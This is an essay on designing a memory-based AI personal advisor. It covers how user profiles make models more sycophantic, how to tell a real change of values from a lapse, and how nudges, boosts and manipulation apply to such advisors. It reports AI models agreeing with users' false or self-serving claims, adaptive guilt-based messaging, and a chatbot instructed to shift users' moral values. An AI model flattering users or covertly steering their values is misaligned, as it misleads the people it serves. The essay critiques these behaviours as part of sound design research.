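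Instructions can help if they are specific. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several prompts on five models. Telling a model to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced sycophancy but also suppressed useful personalization. A prompt that told the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as facts struck a better balance. The separate fields for habits, stated values and guesses would make such an instruction easier to follow.

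### Answering without the profile first

Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its personalized reply with one written without any context, but they did not test this as a remedy. The system would have to write a second reply to every question it checks, although the user would lose no personalization unless the system acted on the difference.

Comparing replies with and without a profile can catch only the agreement that the profile adds, because it misses cases where both replies are equally agreeable. In the paper's own results, GPT 4.1 Mini found no fault with the narrator in 73 percent of replies without a profile, and the profile added 16 points, so the comparison could catch at most those 16 points. It would do more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the profile added 45 points to a starting rate of 30 percent.

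The two replies can also differ for legitimate reasons. A changed answer about whether a medicine is safe is a warning sign, because that answer shouldn't depend on the user's opinions. But advice about taking a promotion should reflect what the woman values, so the system could instead check whether the personalized reply has dropped a criticism or consideration that appears in the impersonal one. If only the impersonal reply suggests apologizing to her daughter, something in the profile removed that suggestion, and the advisor should be able to explain why. Providers can run the same comparison before release.

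### Changing the question or the training

A system could also turn the user's statements into questions before the model answers. "I was right to stay, because she won't remember it" would become "Was it right to stay, and is she likely to remember?" The evidence for this is indirect and comes from work cited by Jain and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed more with a belief stated in the first person than with the same belief in the third person. Fanous and colleagues found more agreement when users put their view in the original question than when they raised it after the model had answered.

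Rewriting the woman's statements as neutral questions would hide how strongly she feels, which the advisor often needs to know when giving personal advice. The method also suits factual claims better than values. "She won't remember it" may be false, but turning "evenings are for family" into an open question every time would make her defend a commitment she has already made. A reasonable compromise is to rewrite the factual claims and leave the values as she stated them.

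Training might reduce the tendency to agree at its source, but the evidence so far suggests modest gains. In three collections of human ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so removing the ratings that favor agreement would discard many good examples.

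The same researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that rewarded one of these values or its opposite. Models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained toward the opposites and 37.9 percent for those trained with a neutral judge. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, 6 points, and its grading instructions had rewarded replies that "validate their views." Rewarding the opposite of supportiveness would be a poor way to train an advisor for people in distress, but the instructions could reward care for the person without rewarding agreement with her claims.

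The newest models in these experiments are Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so none of the experiments covers the models of late 2026. The tiny increase for Claude 4.6 Opus in the Meta test suggests that a model can read a profile without becoming much more agreeable. But results on one test don't carry over reliably to another. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' disputes, while its successor, GPT-5.2, failed 59 percent of PersistBench's sycophancy items, the lowest failure rate of any model tested. A provider therefore has to test each new model with the memory system it will use.

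## Telling a change of values from a lapse

An advisor that doesn't simply agree with its user needs a way to respond when she rejects part of her record. In the promotion example, the assistant might mention that the new job probably means more late evenings, and remind the woman that last spring she said evenings are for family. She answers, "I don't really believe that anymore." Her values may have changed since spring, or she may want the job and find the old value inconvenient this week.

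Lang called this the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she now says she holds. An advisor that always dropped anchor would still protect family evenings years after she had stopped caring about them. If it always chased the horizon, it would accept every excuse, and once it had removed the old value from her profile, it would find no mismatch between her values and her behavior to ask her about.

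*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that holds people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow, and it proposes rapid updates to the system's model of those values. Rapid updates help after a real change, but they also lead the system to treat a bad week as a change of values.

### Two models and three explanations

Lang's advisor would maintain and revise two models of its user, a "digital duplicate" of the person she is now and a projection of her aspirational self. For each question, it would compare them and give the reply most likely to narrow the gap. In Lang's example, a host offers a traveler a meat dish, and the advisor's right reply depends on whether the traveler aspires to be a strict vegetarian or just to think more carefully about food. The aspirational model should also cover how the user wants to get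 there, since a person who hopes to lose 20 pounds by Christmas may not want to do it in a month. Similarly, the woman who wants to run a department "one day" may not mean this year.

The traveler might not recognize himself in the advisor's description of a vegetarian. Lang offered three explanations. The model may be wrong, because the traveler never aspired to be a vegetarian. He may have had that aspiration and changed. Or the model may be right, and he is denying a value he still holds, out of weakness of will or poor self-knowledge. "I never thought that" suggests a faulty model, and "I no longer think that" suggests a change. But a person making excuses can use either phrase, and may believe it.

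### Why people disown values they still hold

Weakness of will, or *akrasia*, traditionally means acting against one's own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. He agrees that it would be best to stop but keeps drinking. Sam's case is easy for a user model because he still believes he should stop. It is harder to classify a drinker who decides, once the bottle is open, that early starts are overrated. The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that temptation normally shifts people's judgment in this way, so the drinker could be sincere and still be giving in.

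Holton preferred to define weakness of will as the failure to keep a resolution, an intention formed to withstand an inclination the person expects to feel later. Suppose someone resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because he knows he will feel lazy. He shows weakness of will if he then stays home out of laziness, but not if he stays home because he has broken his leg. The advisor can apply the same test to the woman if it has stored her reasons. If she resolved to leave at six because she always finds one more email to answer, then staying for one more email is a lapse. Staying for a call that her manager schedules for six is more like missing the run because of a broken leg.

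Alison McIntyre compared people who break a resolution and admit that they should have kept it with people who decide that it was never worth keeping. She thought that the first group usually does better, since staying clearheaded under temptation is a modest achievement. An advisor that deletes a value whenever the user disowns it encourages users to act like the second group. It will raise the subject again next week if the woman says, "I should have gone home," but leave her alone if she says that evenings don't matter.

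### When the lapse is the better judgment

People who act against their considered judgment are sometimes right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. His judgment gives weight to the property rights of Jim's owner and ignores his own affection for Jim. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness each time she reconsiders. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgment, but she has good reasons to leave because her talents don't suit the field.

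Defenders of the traditional view answer that Huck and Emily still reason badly, because they act against their own conclusions. Even if they are right, an advisor still has to decide which of Emily's attitudes to support. An advisor that kept to her stated goal would have helped her persevere in the wrong career, even with months of messages about how miserable she was. A repeated lapse is therefore evidence about the value as well as the person's willpower. The woman's late evenings may show that she has outgrown a rule she learned as a child.

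### Values a person is still acquiring

Lang took much of his account from the philosopher Agnes Callard. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes aspiration as the work of acquiring a new value. The aspirant acts on *proleptic* reasons, which make some sense to her now but which she will fully grasp only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. Someone learning to appreciate wine, for instance, can't yet say what she is supposed to be tasting.

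Callard also distinguishes having a value from concluding that one ought to have it. A user who says "Evenings are for family" could mean either, and the advisor should find out which. Because an aspirant is guided by the person she hopes to become, an advisor can't judge her aspiration by how well it fits her current values. A new department head who finds the work awkward for six months may still come to love it.

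Lang used Callard's distinction between two kinds of conflict to decide when an advisor should suspect akrasia, or weakness of will. In an *extrinsic* conflict, circumstances prevent a person from acting on two compatible values, as when she has one day in a town with both fine hiking and a world-class orchestra. In an *intrinsic* conflict, the two outlooks are so opposed that a person can't hold both at once. An aspiring vegetarian, for example, thinks the taste of meat shouldn't count at all, but is still drawn to it. Callard holds that akrasia arises only in intrinsic conflicts. The akratic person says what matters according to her dominant outlook, which she endorses after deliberating, but acts on a reason from a subordinate one. Lang would have the advisor support the dominant outlook by default, while watching for signs that the subordinate one is a new aspiration.

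The woman's conflict could be of either kind. She may love both her work and her family but have too few hours, and need help with weighing and planning. Or each outlook may make the other look bad, so that going home seems unserious and staying late seems like neglect. The distinction is useful for choosing questions, but it can't rule out a lapse. Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, argued that a desire can be stronger than the value a person puts on its object, for example because the reward is close. If he is right, she could give in to the urge to answer one more email without any deep conflict.

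Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard’s “Aspiration”*, noted that a person in her first months of yoga may not know whether she is starting to enjoy it or only telling herself so, and her friends can't tell either. Other changes involve no aspiration. Someone who gets up early because she has no other time to exercise may discover a year later that she has become a morning person. She might be unable to say what changed, although the change is real.

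### Experiences that no record can predict

Some changes are too large for a person to foresee. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it and it also changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* surveys the resulting debate, including the objection that people can learn a good deal beforehand from babysitting or from friends. Running a department may or may not be transformative for the woman, but her profile contains only the views of someone who hasn't done it.

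Richard Pettigrew proposed that people facing such choices combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. A version with only two selves shows what this would require of an advisor. Let $w$ be the weight on last spring's values and $1-w$ the weight on today's. Suppose that, compared with declining, accepting the job scores $-4$ by last spring's values and $+2$ by today's. Its overall value is then

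$$V = -4w + 2(1-w) = 2 - 6w.$$

Accepting scores higher if $w$ is below one third and lower if it is above. Her record doesn't determine $w$, so an advisor using this method would make the decision for her by choosing $w$. Paul objects that the method treats a person's other selves like strangers, and that it may be impossible to compare their scores on a common scale.

People sometimes try to decide in advance how much weight their present values should have later. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. A user could leave the same instruction with an advisor. If she later seems to have lost her ideals, the advisor should remind her of the instruction but not obey it, because obeying would mean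 treating its actual user as an impostor.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit advises taking such decisions in smaller steps and keeping a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The woman could ask to run the department for a month first, which would teach her something she couldn't learn by discussing last spring.

### A procedure for revising the record

Lang's answer to the Anchoring Problem is co-reasoning, a dialogue in which the user and advisor are obliged to give each other reasons. He gave sample questions and a few norms, which a designer can turn into a procedure.

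The advisor should first find out whether the user ever held the value. If the system guessed it and she denies it, the advisor should delete the guess without argument. If she stated it herself, the advisor should show her the exact words and their date. It should avoid telling her who she is, because people readily adopt outside descriptions of themselves, especially ones that seem authoritative, according to *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, a clinician's article in Pursuit.

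If she did hold the value, the advisor should ask what changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists causes from earlier work in economics: habit, satiation, bodily states such as hunger, maturation, conditioning, social influence, and deliberate efforts to change one's tastes. The cause affects how long the change is likely to last, since a change that comes with maturity usually lasts, while one caused by exhaustion may pass within days.

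The advisor itself may have caused the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, gives criteria for when an AI has distorted someone's values. They exclude cases in which a user corrects a factual mistake, discovers a value she already had, or regrets an action without regretting the value behind it. They also exclude genuine moral learning, in which she thinks over an AI's view and feels that it represents her. These categories are useful, but skillful persuasion can also leave people feeling that a view is their own, so the advisor should check its log for earlier suggestions that pushed her the same way.

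Next, the advisor should compare the present case with past ones. Lang would ask whether the value ever seemed too demanding before, whether the user lived up to it then, and what makes this time different. He also thought that a sense of having betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change. These feelings can mislead, though, since Huck Finn felt guilty about doing the right thing.

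The advisor should ask for more explanation of some changes than of others. Lang set a higher standard for changes that are "abrupt, significant, and under-motivated" than for small, well-explained ones. The advisor should also take more care when a change is convenient for the user, whether it favors work or family. A woman who announces after one bad argument at home that she will never work late again is also making an abrupt change that eases her conscience. If the advisor questioned only changes toward ambition, it would be imposing its designer's idea of a good mother.

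When the answers don't show whether the user's values have changed or the user has lapsed, Lang would have the advisor leave its models unchanged until it learns more. For a written profile, that means keeping both statements and marking the question as open.

| What the conversation shows | What the advisor does with the record |
|---|---|
| She never held the value | Deletes or corrects the entry |
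| She held it, and her account of the change holds up | Gives the old entry an end date and adds the new value in her words |
| Her circumstances changed, but the value didn't | Keeps the value and revises the plan that went with it |
| She still holds it but doesn't act on it | Keeps it and offers help with the obstacle |
| The evidence points both ways | Keeps both statements, marks them unresolved, and asks again later |

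### Two conversations that begin alike

In both versions below, the advisor shows the woman her words from last spring. She answers, "I don't really believe that anymore," and the advisor asks what changed.

In one version, she says she ran the department for eight weeks in the summer while her boss was on leave. "I grew up thinking a good mother is home by six," she says. "Then I wasn't, and we were fine. We have Saturday mornings now, and they're better than the evenings ever were." The advisor asks whether she thought so before the offer came. She says she did, and that she and her husband talked about it in August. She rereads the old entry and says it sounds like her own mother. The eight weeks appear in her calendar. The advisor marks the old entry as ending in the summer and adds a new one: "Time with family matters, but it doesn't have to be evenings." It also becomes more confident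 that she wants to run a department.

In the other version, she says, "Nothing, really. It's just unrealistic. Everyone at my level works late." The advisor asks when she started to see it that way, and she says this week, since the offer. It tells her that she said much the same during the budget deadline in September, and that two weeks later she asked for help keeping her evenings free. It asks whether this time is different. "I don't know," she says. "I still feel awful about the birthday dinner." The advisor keeps the value, adds today's remark with its date, and marks the question open. It suggests that she ask how many evenings the job really takes, and offers to return to the subject on the weekend, when she isn't about to answer her boss.

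The advisor shouldn't call her weak-willed in the second version, because her guilt could be left over from a rule she no longer accepts. She is also free to take the job in either version, since the procedure governs only what the advisor writes down.

### Whether an advisor may doubt its user

Queloz objected that an advisor has an unfair advantage in such a dispute. It can always tell the user, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions," and she may find perfect recall hard to resist. Lang replied that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If 30 close friends and relatives told her the same thing, or she found the pattern in her own journal, she would be right to take it seriously.

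The comparison between thirty friends and the advisor's record is only partly fair, because the friends have watched her from different angles, while one system recorded all 132 occasions by one method and may have influenced some of them. More importantly, a real change of values always looks like an outlier at first. The old entries are good evidence that she used to hold the value but weak evidence that she still does. An advisor may therefore question her testimony and show her the pattern, as long as it also tells her that a new conviction would produce the same pattern.

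Lang would let the advisor refuse to revise its models until the user gives adequate support for the belief that she has changed. He stressed that she doesn't have to justify the new value itself. But this gives the advisor too much power over her record. A better rule is to require co-reasoning for changes the advisor makes on its own after a conversation, and to let the user edit or delete any entry without giving a reason, though the advisor can say once that it disagrees.

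Somebody also has to decide how much explanation is enough. Lang wouldn't leave this to the user, because the advisor would lose its authority if it had to use its old theory of value change to approve a new one. This seems too strict, since constitutions contain rules for their own amendment and remain in force. The user could at least choose, ideally when she isn't facing a decision, how hard the advisor pushes back. The provider would still set the default, and should disclose it.

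### Users who can't or won't explain themselves

Co-reasoning favors people who argue well. A fluent user can produce a good reason for any convenient change, while someone who has changed as gradually as Thomason's morning person may be unable to explain why. Thomason suspected that philosophers overestimate how often people transform themselves deliberately because they tend to be deliberate about their own lives. Consistency over time can partly replace argument, so if the woman gives the same answer in three calm moments over two months, the advisor should accept it even if she never says why.

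Other people will find the questions tiresome or intrusive, and an advisor that presses them will probably get whatever answer ends the conversation. One question is enough for them, and if they ignore it, the advisor can keep both statements and move on. People who often lapse may also gain more from practical help than from discussing their values. The encyclopedia's entry on weakness of will cites evidence that planning ahead and outside support work better than resisting temptation in the moment. Asking the manager to move the six o'clock call could help the woman more than another conversation about what evenings mean to her.

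Lang set aside for future work users who have little self-insight or little capacity for long dialogue. The hardest case is a person with dementia, who may reject values she held for decades and be unable to explain why. Philosophers disagree about whether her earlier or her present preferences should govern her care. An advisor should keep both sets of preferences visible to the people responsible for her, rather than settle the question by updating her profile.

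Lang's case for co-reasoning is conceptual, and he reports no trial of it. Nobody knows how often such a dialogue would distinguish a real change from an excuse, and researchers would struggle to find out because they have no independent record of what a person truly values. The questions may also change the values they are meant to identify. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to shift people's ratings of an immoral event within five minutes while acting as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", and the resulting shifts lasted. An honest advisor would not have instructions to persuade, but the chatbot's methods included questions and comparisons, which co-reasoning also relies on. If the woman still agrees with her updated profile a month later, that could be because the advisor recorded her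 values correctly or because it talked her into them.

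## Choosing acceptable ways to influence the user

Suppose the woman tells her advisor that, whatever she decides about the promotion, she wants to leave work at six on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The advisor no longer has to guess what she wants, but it still has to choose how to help. It could state a fact, send a reminder, change a setting, appeal to her feelings or ask a question. All of these would influence her, and she might resent some of them if she understood how they worked.

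Most of the thinking about which kinds of influence are acceptable comes from a debate over government policy that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein began with their book *Nudge* (2008). A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Sunstein counts reminders, warnings, default settings and GPS devices as nudges, and cautions that an objection to one kind may not apply to another. A designer can turn the objections into tests and apply them to each message the advisor sends.

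### Influence that nobody can avoid

Thaler and Sunstein argued that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and whatever it puts there will sell better. An advisor likewise has to mention one consideration first.

This is true of order and wording, but nobody has to message the woman at 5:45, so a designer who chooses to needs a further justification. Even where some order is unavoidable, choosing one because it is easy to read differs from choosing one because it gets people to say yes.

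### Better off by whose judgment

Thaler and Sunstein justify nudges on the grounds that they should make people better off "as judged by themselves." Sunstein later explained that the goal is people's welfare, and that their own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. He accepts that the phrase is ambiguous, because it could refer to people's judgments before the nudge or after it.

The timing often makes no difference. If the woman wants to mute her email at six and can't find the setting, showing her where it is helps by any standard. If she keeps meaning to leave and keeps failing, she will probably welcome help both on Sunday and a week later.

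The promotion is a harder case. Suppose the advisor mentions the salary first, and she accepts, grows into the job and is glad. If it had first mentioned the evenings she would lose, she might have declined and been just as glad. Both approaches pass the test because each helped shape the judgment she later uses to approve it. Sunstein concedes that the criterion gives no unique answer in such cases.

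The economist Robert Sugden argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the criterion and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman objects to *Nudge*'s standard of "purified" preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they made no reasoning errors. He points out that behavioral economics itself found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

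A designer can respond by relying on the criterion in fewer cases. The advisor may help the woman toward an aim she set before it began influencing her, provided she would still agree after learning how it influenced her. It shouldn't steer a choice where its own influence could determine what she later thinks.

### Getting around a person's reasoning

Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch had raised a different worry in 2010. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes their warning that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing." Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their comparison between a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law forces her to and a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. On this view, a gentle nudge can be more intrusive than an open threat, because the driver has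 weighed the fine and chosen, even if she is unhappy about it, while the man hasn't weighed anything.

Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen replied in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that the charge fits only some nudges. They sorted nudges by whether people can see how they are being influenced and by whether the nudge engages reflection or automatic behavior. A sign telling pedestrians to look right has an obvious purpose and makes them think, while a smaller plate can change how much people eat without their noticing or thinking about it. Other defenders deny that nudges bypass reasoning at all. A default, for example, can work as an implied recommendation, which is a kind of reason.

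The evidence complicates both positions. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people are about equally susceptible to nudges whether they decide automatically or deliberately, and their susceptibility depends instead on whether they already wanted the option. This is reassuring about nudges toward an aim the woman has stated, but it doesn't show that they work by giving her reasons. A designer can test a single message by asking whether it would still serve a purpose for someone who stopped to think about it. "Nothing is due before Friday" would pass this test, but a button that makes staying late look like the odd choice would fail.

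### Influence she can see

In "The Ethics of Nudge" (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge when she encounters it, so it isn't enough for a government to announce that it uses nudges. He also suspected that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, in which case being honest about them would make them less effective. *Emotion Beyond Bias* gives some grounds for optimism, since it reports that disclosing a nudge doesn't reduce people's susceptibility to it.

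To pass Bovens's test, the advisor would have to tell the woman that it is mentioning her evenings first because of what she said on Sunday. A line about "tailored suggestions" in its terms of service would not be enough. A chatbot can give this kind of notice far more easily than a cafeteria. But she can't see the reply she would have received with a different profile, and the model's later explanation may not describe what shaped the reply she got. The system therefore has to log which profile entries and instructions it used and let her open that log.

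Andreas Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* discusses the related objection that nudging gives a government power that citizens can't control. Elections and public scrutiny partly remedy this. An AI advisor's provider doesn't face voters, so the user needs her own means of control, including a way to stop one kind of message without giving up the advisor.

### Nudges that adapt to one person

A cafeteria's layout is the same for everybody. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word *hypernudge* for a system that tracks how each person responds and keeps rearranging the options accordingly. If the woman ignores facts but leaves work when a message mentions her daughter, a hypernudging advisor will mention her daughter more often. An algorithm that keeps whichever messages work will find this tactic without anyone planning it. Because no two users get the same treatment, they can't easily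 compare their experiences.

There is a good argument for adapting to people, though, because a nudge that helps one person can do nothing for another, or even backfire (Peer et al., 2020). In *Personalized nudging*, Mills distinguishes personalizing the option a person is nudged toward from personalizing the way the nudge is delivered. The woman benefits mostly from a personalized option, because she needs an advisor that knows she wants to leave at six on Tuesdays. Most of Yeung's worry concerns delivery, so delivery should adapt only in ways the woman has asked for, such as the time of a reminder.

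Adaptive delivery can turn into manipulation. In "Online Manipulation" (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum counted only hidden influence as manipulation, which seems too narrow because people often recognize a guilt trip and give in anyway. It is safer to treat concealment and exploitation as separate faults, either of which can rule out a message.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge influence that no human intended. A model might make users feel guilty because its training rewarded replies that got results, even though nobody at the provider wanted that. The lack of intent doesn't make the user any better off, so influence has to be judged by how a message works. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in extended reality, offers a usable rule. The system may guide attention, but it must not covertly redirect a person's goals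 or exploit their vulnerabilities.

### How well nudges work

All this would matter less if nudges had no effect, and researchers disagree about how large their effect is. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Its correction for moderate publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and shelve the rest, lowered the average to 0.31, as Dung (2025) notes in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*.

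In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data with a method that averages over several models of which results get published, and they judged the publication bias to be severe.

| Kind of nudge | Examples | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Making facts visible, saying what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 |
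| Assistance | Reminders, help with commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure | Defaults, changes in effort | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 |

"No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether nudges work on average. For all nudges together, the data were about equally likely whether the average effect was zero or not. For information nudges, the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that the effect was real.

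Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91 percent of the published estimates are positive. The models treat the missing negative half as unpublished failures, but perhaps most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

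The article also reports that the effects above zero still average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. The positive half of a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 averages about 0.4, so these averages mostly reflect how much nudges vary. They would be useful to a designer who knew in advance which nudges would have positive effects.

Government trials avoid much of the problem of selective publication. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained every trial run by two American "nudge units" and analyzed the 126 that met their criteria, which covered more than 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 academic papers. In the published version, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small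 samples. They left out defaults, which tend to have larger effects.

Newer reviews also find small average effects. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other techniques, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found no remaining effect on health behavior from telling people what others do. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found a similar result for climate-related behavior.

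If a reminder reduced the woman's chance of working late by 1.4 percentage points, she would gain three or four evenings in a working year of 250 days. The government trials mostly measured single acts such as signing up for a program, so the figure for a daily habit could be quite different. She might also finish the same work at home. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), which analyzed 123 trials, found smaller effects when researchers measured outcomes broadly enough to catch such substitution, and among people with little motivation to begin with.

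### Whether personalization makes nudges stronger

In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tested messages from a language model on 233 students in Beijing dormitories. Every student received a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. One group also received personal suggestions, with an everyday scenario and an estimate of the savings. That group used 32 percent less electricity than before the trial, compared with 16 percent less for students who received only the report. The group's advantage in saving hot water was too small to distinguish from chance.

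An effect of that size is unusual in this literature, but personalization may not be the cause. Nobody received generic suggestions, so the gain could have come from practical advice of any kind. The electricity result is based on 169 students over five weeks.

*Large Language Models Enable Design of Personalized Nudges across Cultures* (Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,495 people in five countries about paying to offset the emissions from a flight. A language model tailored a decoy, an extra option that makes another one look better, to each profile. This raised offsetting by 3 to 7 percent in Germany, Singapore and the United States but did not help in China or India. Decoys also fail the test of offering something relevant to a person who stops to think, because the extra option gives nobody a reason to pay.

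UCLA Anderson Review's *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Nudges* describes a much larger trial that used past behavior to personalize flu-shot messages to nearly three million pharmacy customers. Reminders raised the vaccination rate by about one percentage point among people who had been vaccinated the year before. People who hadn't been vaccinated responded no more to an informative text than to a plain reminder, although a two-minute video had seemed to help such people in an earlier study. Together, these results suggest that personalization can help, especially in choosing between a reminder and an explanation, but they don't show that an advisor can steer people toward any choice.

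Weak effects don't make a dubious nudge acceptable, either. Dung argues that even if a less effective nudge does less harm, it also brings less benefit, while some objections, such as that the nudge is concealed, stay just as strong when it fails. If guilt gets the woman home on three extra evenings a year, she will still have read a hundred guilt-inducing messages.

### Boosts and self-nudges

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed *boosts* as an alternative to nudges in 2017. A boost builds a person's own competence to decide, so the benefit can outlast the intervention. Their examples include teaching people to turn percentages into counts. If 1 percent of women have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a false alarm to 9 percent of healthy women, many people conclude that a woman who tests positive probably has the disease. But of 1,000 women, 10 have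 the disease and 9 of those test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 healthy women, so only 9 of the 98 positive results are correct. Someone who learns this method can use it on the next test without help.

A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it is hard to deliver secretly. Koralus's *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues for AI that asks good questions and supports open inquiry instead of steering people.

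Boosts also have limits. Learning takes time and attention, which the woman may lack at 5:45. Boosts don't help when skill isn't the problem, as when her manager schedules a call for six. The designer still chooses which skill to teach, and teaching her to say no to colleagues steers her differently from teaching her to work faster. There is also no good evidence that boosts work better than nudges on average. Kaiser and colleagues' corrected figure doesn't compare the two, because it pools them with incentives.

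In *self-nudging*, which Samuli Reijula and Hertwig described in 2022, people arrange their own surroundings to influence their own behavior. For example, they might put fruit at the front of the fridge to eat better, or leave their phone in the kitchen to help them sleep. An advisor can explain how such changes work and help the user make them. Because the user chooses both the aim and the method, they know about the influence and can end it.

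Self-nudging does little for people who never get around to setting it up, though they may need it most. The advisor can also steer users by choosing which self-nudges to suggest. And a self-nudge can stay in place after the user's reasons for it no longer apply, so each one should expire after a few weeks unless the user renews it.

### Lang's default of minimal influence

Lang calls the risk that an advisor will determine its user's values while trying to describe them the *Interference Problem*. He expects the risk to depend on how often and how trustingly the person uses it, how it interacts with her and how vulnerable she is. Some people will consult an advisor once in a blue moon, out of curiosity. Others may trust it as Otto trusts his notebook. (Otto, a character in a philosophical thought experiment, has Alzheimer's disease and relies on the notebook as his memory.)

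Lang would let users choose how much influence they want. For those without a strong view, the advisor should be "influentially conservative," keeping to formal text and factual answers worded as neutrally as possible.

This is a sensible starting point, because many of the faults above lie in the delivery. But plain delivery doesn't make the content neutral. "You've worked late on 60 percent of evenings" and "you have nine unanswered emails" are both factual, but the first encourages the woman to leave and the second encourages her to keep working. Saying nothing also has a drawback, since her inbox and her manager will go on influencing her.

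Lang admits that users can't easily foresee how an advisor tailored to them will behave, which weakens their consent to stronger influence. The woman can judge a particular message for the next three weeks much better than a general instruction to "be tougher on me." People who consult an advisor many times a day and have few others to talk to may be the most eager to hand over control. The advisor should stay close to the default for them even when they ask for stronger influence, though this is paternalistic.

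### One reminder in five forms

It is 5:45 on Tuesday, and the woman is still at her desk. The advisor could send any of these:

- **Information:** "You've worked late on six of the last ten evenings. Nothing on your list is due before Friday."
- **A reminder she chose:** "On Sunday you asked me to tell you when it's 5:45. It's 5:45."
- **A default:** "Your email will pause at six. Tap here to keep it on."
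- **An emotional appeal:** "Your daughter had her birthday dinner without you. Don't let her down again tonight."
- **A skill-building question:** "Before you open the next email, what would go wrong if it waited until morning?"

| Form | Does it serve an aim she set? | Can she see how it works? | Does it give her something to weigh? | Does it leave her weak spots alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Mostly, but not which facts it leaves out | Yes | Yes |
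| Chosen reminder | Yes | Yes | Little, since she did the weighing on Sunday | Yes |
| Default | Yes, but she didn't choose the method | Yes, because the message announces it | No | No, it relies on inertia |
| Emotional appeal | Yes | Not why it picked the dinner | A little | No, it uses her guilt |
| Question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The forms of influence that do best here have a weaker record of changing behavior than some others. In Maier and colleagues' analysis, information and reminders had an average effect close to zero, while the category that includes defaults kept the largest, though uncertain, estimate. The pause would therefore be worth offering on Sunday as a self-nudge. If she accepts it, inertia helps her follow a plan she made, whereas imposing it would also take away a small opportunity to decide. Schubert (2015) treats agency as a capacity that a person builds over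 a lifetime, and she won't build it by leaving a setting unchanged.

The question comes closest to a boost, because she can learn to ask it herself. But repetition can make it annoying, and by the tenth Tuesday she will have stopped reading it. The advisor should drop the question once she asks it out of habit or says it doesn't help.

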